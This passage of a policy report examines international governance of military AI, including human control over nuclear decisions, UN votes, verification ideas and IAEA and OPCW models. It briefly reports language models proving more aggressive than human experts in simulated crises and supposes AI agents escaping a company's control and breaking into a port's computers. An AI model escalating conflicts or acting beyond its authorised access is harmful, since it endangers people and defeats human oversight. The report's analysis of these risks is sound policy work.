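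These games can't be used to estimate how likely AI is to start a nuclear war. Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A program that classifies satellite signals doesn't plan how to win a crisis, so the results have little bearing on early warning. They are more relevant to tools that draft options or predict an enemy's response, although an army would probably give such a tool different training and instructions. The games also didn't include a human leader who could reject the advice. Payne had no human players for comparison, but he cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China.

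### What governments have promised

In a working paper for the 2022 NPT review conference, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and intelligence. The three countries also promised procedures that would give leaders enough time to gather information and consider what to do.

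The United States put the same language on human control in the February 2023 draft of a wider declaration on military AI but removed it before the launch that November. Su and colleagues report that US consultations with allies had suggested the subject needed "much more discussion". The language returned in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding text from a summit on military AI in Seoul. Sixty of the 100 countries there adopted the Blueprint, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). Pakistan endorsed it, as did the three Western nuclear powers. China attended but did not endorse it, and the hosts had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

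Two months later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and stressed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This brought China into the group, but on narrower terms, because the statement covered only that decision and not programs that warn of an attack. Russia was reportedly reluctant to discuss a joint commitment by the five NPT nuclear-weapon states.

In 2025, Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico proposed a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, according to CounterPunch's *Is Artificial Intelligence in Charge of Nuclear Weapons?* (2026). The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December.

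| Text | Date | Support | What people must control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper for the NPT conference | July 2022 | France, the United Kingdom, the United States | Actions critical to informing and carrying out nuclear decisions | Joint policy statement |
| Seoul Blueprint for Action | September 2024 | About 60 countries, including four with nuclear weapons | The same | Non-binding summit text |
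| Biden-Xi statement | November 2024 | China and the United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Statement by two leaders, not a treaty |
| General Assembly resolution 80/23 | December 2025 | 118 in favour, nine against, 44 abstentions | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Adopted, but not legally binding |

The 2026 NPT review conference added nothing to this list. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that it ended in May without consensus. No regular review conference has reached consensus since 2010.

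António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that bringing AI into nuclear command would be "a recipe for catastrophe" and that humans alone must decide on nuclear use, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His speech did not bind any government. Ten days later, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned about AI in early-warning systems, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

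### Why nuclear-armed states opposed the resolution

Six of the nine votes against resolution 80/23 came from nuclear-armed states: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that all nuclear-weapon states opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

France, Britain and the United States had already promised something very similar, so their votes probably reflected an objection less to human control than to having other states set the terms. The Assembly "demanded" human control and oversight "pending the total elimination" of nuclear weapons, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The preamble to the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025)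 begins by describing disarmament as the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use. A government that relies on nuclear deterrence has reason to dislike that framing, whatever it thinks about AI.

On the same day, the General Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to five, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). France and the United Kingdom neither opposed it nor abstained, so their objection seems specific to the nuclear resolution. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea opposed both resolutions and may not want the UN to deal with military AI at all.

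Some of these governments may also want to keep the option of using AI in nuclear command and control. Su and colleagues suggest that states that feel militarily weaker may accept the risks of AI in the hope of strengthening their nuclear forces. But a vote against the resolution is not evidence that a government plans to automate a launch.

### What counts as a human in the loop?

The usual shorthand for these promises is a "human in the loop". Vladislav Chernavskikh of SIPRI told the news agency IPS that governments broadly agree on human control in nuclear decisions but have no consensus on what it means.

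Two very different systems could both meet a promise to keep a human in the loop. In one, officers assess the raw sensor data themselves and a president spends ten minutes with advisers before deciding. In the other, a program declares an attack, recommends a response and gives the president one minute to approve it. A third system could launch by itself unless someone stopped it. Most people would say that this breaks the promise, but a government could still argue that a person supervises the system.

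Countries also differ in who may authorise nuclear use and how much they reveal about the process. Su and colleagues argue that this makes a common definition harder to reach. They consider "human in the loop" too narrow because it mainly addresses the risk of accidental or mistaken use. They propose keeping the general promise and adding specific limits for the most concerning systems, including some conventional ones. For example, nuclear-armed states might agree never to let a program assess an attack using data from only one type of sensor.

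Rauf objects that the speed of advanced AI would make meaningful oversight nearly impossible in a crisis, and that even the designers may be unable to explain why a program produced a particular warning. If the program's advice led to disaster, the developer, the commander and the government could each blame someone else. His argument is strongest against a system that gives officers only a conclusion, and weaker against one that also shows them the sensor data and leaves them time to examine it.

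The phrase is still useful because it is the one idea that China and the United States have both accepted, and because it rules out fully automatic launch, which might tempt a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible because it reduces human control. A promise not to exploit that effect is meaningful, though it covers little of what happens before the launch order.

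### Could an outsider check the promise?

Su and colleagues think verifying limits on AI in nuclear systems would require access that is "practically impossible", even between cooperating states. A missile looks the same whether or not AI helped to choose its target. Even an inspector who found an AI program would struggle to show how much it had influenced a decision. Less intrusive measures could still give outsiders some evidence.

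The simplest measure would be for each nuclear-armed state to declare the functions for which it uses AI, such as warning, intelligence or communications, and those from which it excludes AI. Nobody could confirm the list directly, but a government that lied would risk exposure by a leak or a foreign intelligence service. An enemy would learn from a detailed, truthful list where to aim a cyberattack, so states would probably keep their declarations vague.

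States could also exchange procedures, including how many people must confirm a warning, whether those people see the original data, and what they do if the program fails. Two governments could at least learn whether they mean the same thing by human control. But a written procedure doesn't show what officers do under pressure, and an enemy that knew how long each step takes could plan an attack around those delays.

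A demonstration would provide better evidence. A state could invite observers to a training centre, feed false warnings into a copy of the system and let them watch how officers respond. If the officers rejected all 20 false warnings in an exercise, observers could be 95% confident that they would accept fewer than about 14% of such warnings in the same conditions (0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86). That limit is not very reassuring when the risk is nuclear war, and officers who know they are being watched will be unusually careful. A state could also run an exercise with the AI switched off, which would show that its people can manage without the program but not that they do so in practice. An information barrier could hide some secrets from observers but would not solve these problems.

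Countries could agree to notify each other of false alarms in which AI played a part. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971, promising to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. Other countries might be able to check some reports, for example if they had noticed bombers or submarines going on alert. They would have no way of knowing about an alarm that officers dismissed without any visible response. Governments would also be reluctant to admit that their warning systems make mistakes, but an occasional honest report could help another country find the same fault in its own system. Su and colleagues suggest longer-term measures, including hotlines, joint data centres and centres for reducing the risk from AI incidents.

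Governments could also promise to store their warheads some distance from their missiles, which would be easier to check than a promise of human control. Observers could look for the warheads or for the vehicles that move them. Launching would take hours, which would leave plenty of time to correct a false warning, whatever software had produced it. But the country could no longer launch while under attack, and the measure would not work for submarines on patrol. Most nuclear powers would probably find this promise much harder to accept than one about human control.

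### The case for and against using the IAEA

The IAEA has one advantage over meetings of the NPT's members, which is that it includes more of the nuclear-armed states. Su and colleagues point out that the NPT meetings exclude India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, so the five recognised nuclear powers might fear that any limit agreed there would put them at a disadvantage. Of those four, only North Korea is outside the IAEA.

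The Agency also has experience with sensitive reports. Under a convention adopted in 1986 after the Chernobyl accident, governments notify it of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. It could plausibly collect declarations about AI or reports on past false alarms in a similar way, if its members agreed that this was within its powers. Su and colleagues see a possible model for making AI more reliable in the Agency's civilian safety standards and its peer reviews, in which foreign specialists examine a country's practice.

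The same paper adds that the NPT limits how far states can take such cooperation when nuclear weapons are involved. Even unclassified details of a command system could help an enemy disable it. The Agency's inspectors have no special knowledge of how an officer interprets a missile warning. During a false alarm, the two capitals would need a direct line, because sending messages through Vienna would take minutes that neither side could spare.

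The IAEA could also risk its reputation by collecting state declarations that it could not test. The public might assume that the Agency had verified them, and governments could then cite its name in support of unverified promises. The Agency could reduce this risk by publishing the declarations as the states' own claims and refusing to certify them.

Nuclear-armed states that will not accept a General Assembly resolution on human control are very unlikely to accept IAEA inspectors in their command posts. Pairs of rivals would probably handle demonstrations and exchanges of procedure better without the Agency, since each already knows something about the other's forces and has the strongest interest in asking difficult questions. The Agency could be most useful in keeping states' declarations and circulating reports of past incidents to countries outside those private talks, since those countries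 would also suffer if a warning system failed.

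## Other bodies that deal with military AI

Several UN bodies, a series of summits and a new channel between the United States and China already do some of the work on military AI that governments might otherwise give to the IAEA. They draft standards, collect evidence and host talks, but none can inspect a military AI system. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects military sites to verify the ban on chemical weapons, is in some ways a better model for military AI than the IAEA.

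### The talks on autonomous weapons

The longest-running talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Governments adopted this treaty in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each binds only the states that accept it. The Convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. They decide by consensus, so one government can block a new protocol.

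A group of government experts has led the work on autonomous weapons since 2017. Its members agree that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. Many also support a two-tier approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with that law and restrict the rest. But *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes deep disagreements about what the rules should cover.

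India, Japan and Singapore want the rules to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets by themselves. They fear that a broader definition would include guided missiles. Most other states, including the United Kingdom and Switzerland, think that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that listing identification separately could make the definition too narrow. For example, an officer might tell a drone to attack a certain type of radar, and the drone might choose one of several and strike it. Under the narrow definition, a government could argue that the officer identified the target, so the drone is exempt.

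States also disagree about whether the law requires human control over weapons. In 2025 most states endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which allows the amount of control to vary with the situation. Austria and Pakistan argue that the law of armed conflict already requires such control. The United States considers it useful guidance but not a legal duty. If Austria and Pakistan are right, a weapon without such control is already illegal for every country, including those that never sign a new protocol.

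The experts reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement before the Convention's review conference in November 2026, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). They left open whether the agreement would be legally binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries then proposed formal negotiations on a binding text. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

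The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an agreement over the next two years, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The experts may also recommend whether the agreement should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Both have a point, because the experts now have a mandate to write an agreement, which they lacked before, but the governments that opposed a binding text can still block one in 2028.

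Supporters of a treaty could avoid the consensus rule by moving the talks to the UN General Assembly or outside the UN. In October 2026, 163 states backed an Assembly committee's call to negotiate an agreement. Governments negotiated the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions outside the UN. The United States, Russia and China have never joined either, and they probably wouldn't join a treaty on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues found that most states still preferred to work through the Convention in 2025.

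The Convention has no inspectors, so even a strong protocol might leave nobody to check compliance. States mostly rely on their own legal reviews of new weapons, which a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to conduct. An outside inspector would struggle to apply the two-tier rule, because using the same weapon might be lawful in an empty stretch of sea but unlawful in a city.

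### The General Assembly process

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons do not cover many military uses of AI, such as programs that sift intelligence or suggest targets to an officer. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed resolution 79/239, which asked the Secretary-General to gather governments' views on these other uses. Thirty-one states had sent submissions by the time he published his report, A/80/78, in June 2025. A similar request about autonomous weapons had drawn 73 the year before. Bruun and colleagues suggest that states have more developed positions on autonomous weapons, or are better able to address them.

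The Secretary-General's report lists states alphabetically, and none of the first 25, from Argentina to Russia, asked for a body like the IAEA. South Korea mentioned the Agency, but only to say that the Agency could use AI to make its safeguards more efficient. Egypt wanted a single UN platform for military AI but warned against "arbitrary international oversight mechanisms".

A few submissions came closer to proposing inspections. Mexico asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons with "effective implementation, monitoring and accountability mechanisms", but did not say who would do the monitoring. Argentina wanted "verifiable safeguards" but did not explain what it meant by them. China proposed a system for testing and assessing military AI, with different levels of management for different applications, but seemed to leave much of the regulation to national governments. Iran, which still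 had IAEA inspectors on its territory at the time, preferred binding agreements to voluntary norms but did not ask for inspections.

Pakistan proposed the most detailed plan. It suggested that existing UN bodies divide the work, with the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member negotiating forum in Geneva, handling nuclear risks through measures such as a ban on using AI to target nuclear command systems. Pakistan also proposed that the Secretary-General publish regular assessments of military AI, based on information that states volunteer. These might eventually lead to a UN register of military uses. The register would resemble the declarations that inspectors start from, but nobody would have the right to check it.

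The Assembly had asked about opportunities and risks, not about institutions, so these submissions do not show that states reject an IAEA for AI. But many states discussed at length where talks should take place, and if inspection had been a priority for them, some would presumably have mentioned it.

Guterres recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. In December 2025 the Assembly responded with resolution 80/58, which scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026, open to all UN members, companies, researchers and campaign groups. Bruun and colleagues think the Assembly chose Geneva to use the expertise that diplomats there have gained from the autonomous weapons talks.

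The General Assembly's main advantage is that every UN member has a vote and none has a veto. But its resolutions on military AI do not bind governments, and it cannot send inspectors into a country that refuses them. The Security Council can impose binding duties, but its September 2025 debate on AI was not meant to produce a decision.

### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in 2023. The Netherlands and 57 other countries agreed on a short call to action there. The second summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced the Blueprint for Action, which includes the pledge on human control of nuclear weapons.

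The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, five months later than planned. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration. They included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. The United States had endorsed the Seoul text, so the summits have lost the support of the leading military power.

The summits' hosts can draft a text quickly because they don't have to wait for consensus among all UN members. They can also invite companies, and they have organised regional workshops. At one in Chile in June 2024, diplomats and defence officials from a dozen Latin American and Caribbean countries discussed responsible use of military AI. Such workshops may be more useful to small countries than a declaration. Russia calls the summits divisive and says their texts cannot be a basis for further work because they ignore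 the views of some states.

The United States also launched a Political Declaration on military AI in 2023. It calls on governments to test their systems rigorously, give each one a clearly defined use, and have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones. Austria and Germany have led a working group whose members share good practice on oversight. Any of these commitments could form the basis of a common standard, but each government decides for itself whether it has met them.

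### The UN's new AI panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed on the terms for two bodies whose mandates cover only non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and assesses the technology's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments, companies and others discuss cooperation on AI.

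The panel can still be somewhat useful to armed forces, which often adapt commercial models. If it reported that the leading language models tend to invent details when they summarise long documents, a defence ministry could test for the same fault in an intelligence tool built on one of them. But the panel has no mandate to investigate how the military version behaves or how officers use it.

### UNIDIR's centre and forum

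In summer 2026, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) set up a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, the UN's first permanent platform on these issues. Robin Geiss, the institute's head, said that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had all helped to fund it, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

The United States and Russia gave that support despite having voted against both of the Assembly's 2025 resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons. They may still not want rules. UNIDIR is a research institute and cannot bind them to anything, so they risk little by funding its work and may gain some influence over it. The centre's budget may also depend on their goodwill. If it published evidence that a donor's targeting software had killed civilians, that donor could stop paying. The IAEA is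 somewhat better protected because its members owe regular contributions, though large contributors can pay late.

UNIDIR planned to launch a forum within the centre on 22 October 2026 for "actors from every relevant sector and all over the world". Geiss was vague about what it would do. Agreeing on terms would be a sensible early task. Geiss said that AI was entering so many areas, including early warning and reconnaissance, that it was hard to tell at what point people lose control. Russia and several Western governments disagree about whether phrases such as "meaningful human control" are useful. Researchers could compare what each government means by them without asking any government to change its position.

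The centre is also developing voluntary guidelines for companies that make military AI, and UNIDIR planned to consult defence firms, software developers, subcontractors and investors. Geiss argues that companies' design decisions determine whether a system is reliable and can operate lawfully. For example, a targeting tool could show the officer the original image beside each recommendation, or only a score out of 100. Showing only the score would make mistakes much harder to notice. Guidelines could recommend showing the image, but a company could ignore them if its military customer preferred speed.

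A third project deals with armed groups, which Geiss says already use AI to plan and carry out operations. An agency modelled on the IAEA could do little about them, because its inspectors would need an invitation or a treaty, and an armed group would provide neither. UNIDIR can still collect evidence of what these groups do and pass it to governments.

### The channel between the United States and China

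On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents. ABC News describes it as a proposed alert system for issues that could threaten national security. The US government also announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

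Suppose an American company loses control of AI agents during a test, and they break into the computers of a Chinese port. Chinese officials might take this for a deliberate attack by the US military. A quick message from the US government with technical details could help them stop the agents and might prevent retaliation. But Chinese officials would have to believe the message, and a government that had ordered the attack might send the same one. A channel for such messages would therefore work better if each side had already reported a few minor incidents truthfully.

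The channel connects the two countries with the most powerful AI. But it is meant for managing accidents and does not limit any weapon, and the term "national security" is too broad to settle which military failures they would report. Other countries have no right to the information, even if they use software with the same fault. If an American drone crashed in a third country because of a software error, the channel would not require anyone to tell that country's government.

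### The chemical weapons model

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is a closer model than the IAEA for a military AI inspectorate. It verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, including all five NPT nuclear-weapon states. The same ban applies to every member, so the United States and Russia had to declare their stocks, open military depots to inspectors and destroy the weapons under supervision. By July 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents.

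The Convention also has a useful way of handling things that have both civilian and military uses. It bans toxic chemicals for any purpose it does not expressly permit, and the types and quantities a state holds must fit the permitted purpose. Chlorine is legal for treating water, for example, but is a chemical weapon when used in a bomb. In A/80/78, New Zealand notes that this "general-purpose criterion" already forbids using AI to develop chemical weapons.

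A similar rule for AI might allow image recognition in general and ban it in weapons that choose human targets by themselves. This would suit governments such as India's, which want to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. But chemical inspectors can check whether a quantity fits its stated purpose, and would suspect a laboratory that said it needed 50 tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient for research. AI inspectors could not use this check, because one copy of a targeting program is enough for an entire army.

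If a member suspects another of cheating, it can request a challenge inspection of any site in that country, including a military base, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if at least 31 members vote against it within 12 hours. The difficulty of winning votes therefore falls on the accused state, whereas it usually falls on those who want an international body to act.

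No member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to be innocent. It might also demand an inspection in return. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine. The organisation investigated those attacks without a challenge inspection. A 1998 US law also weakens the rule by letting the president refuse an inspection in the United States on national security grounds.

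The timetable would be much too slow for AI. The host country gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive and can then take up to 108 hours to let them inside the site, which makes five days in all. Inspectors can watch vehicles leaving during part of this time, and chemical traces may remain on walls and in soil, but an army could delete a model or send it to another base within minutes, without using a vehicle.

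The rules that protect military secrets would cause even more trouble. During a challenge inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment, limit laboratory tests to the banned chemicals and log off its computer systems. These precautions are reasonable when inspectors are looking for nerve agents, but AI inspectors would need to examine the computer systems themselves.

Governments also had less to lose by giving up chemical weapons than they would by giving up military AI. Gas is difficult to use, modern armies have protective equipment, and the major powers had weapons they considered more effective. Most of those powers expect AI to be useful in almost everything their armed forces do. The OPCW is therefore a better precedent for banning one narrow use of AI, such as weapons that select and attack people without human control, than for regulating military AI as a whole.

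### One agency or several?

The table shows who currently performs the five roles and what is still missing from each.

| Role | Who performs it for military AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Assess evidence | UNIDIR, and the Secretary-General when the Assembly asks | Test results and incident data from armed forces |
| Set standards | The autonomous weapons talks, the REAIM summits, the US-led declaration | Binding rules and common tests |
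| Verify compliance | Nobody | A rule precise enough to check, and access to military systems |
| Host talks and take incident reports | The Geneva talks, UNIDIR's forum, the US-China channel | A way for other countries to send and receive reports |
| Assist states | Hosts of regional workshops, UN disarmament staff | Expert help on the scale of the IAEA's nuclear programmes |

A single agency would make it easier for small countries to take part, since they cannot send experts to every meeting and some have no diplomatic mission in Geneva. It could also use one set of definitions, so that a government could not call a system a weapon in one forum and a decision aid in another. Because the same model may help an army to order spare parts, search drone footage and recommend targets, the agency's inspectors or testers could examine the model once and then look separately at each use.

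Many governments say they want to avoid fragmentation, but they disagree about where the work should take place. Russia prefers the expert group on autonomous weapons, where consensus gives it a veto. Egypt wants a new process at the UN and says the expert group does not include every country and lacks the mandate for such a broad subject. France wants one framework in which the states that build these systems participate actively and decisions respect consensus. Governments would have to settle this dispute before they could merge everything into one agency, and that might take years.

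Pakistan argues that "no single forum or instrument will suffice", because military AI raises strategic, humanitarian, legal and technical problems that require different kinds of knowledge. An expert on the law of armed conflict can help write rules for drones but probably knows little about missile warning. The problems also require different levels of secrecy. Two nuclear powers might discuss a false alarm with each other but not in front of more than 100 other governments. Rules on autonomous weapons, however, need many countries to join because so many can build or buy them.

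Dividing the work also means that a dispute in one forum need not stop the others. At the November 2026 conference, procedural disagreements prevented a review of how countries were carrying out the Convention's existing rules. If incident reports and help for small countries had depended on the same consensus, they could have stopped as well.

For now, the case for using several bodies is stronger than the case for a single agency. Such an agency would be useful mainly for its inspectors, but governments have not agreed on any rule about military AI for them to check. Meanwhile, the existing bodies can improve definitions, tests and incident reporting if they share their results. If states later accept a ban on a specific use, they can design an inspectorate around it, as they did for chemical weapons. The main risk of waiting is that armies may by then depend on the systems the ban would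 cover.
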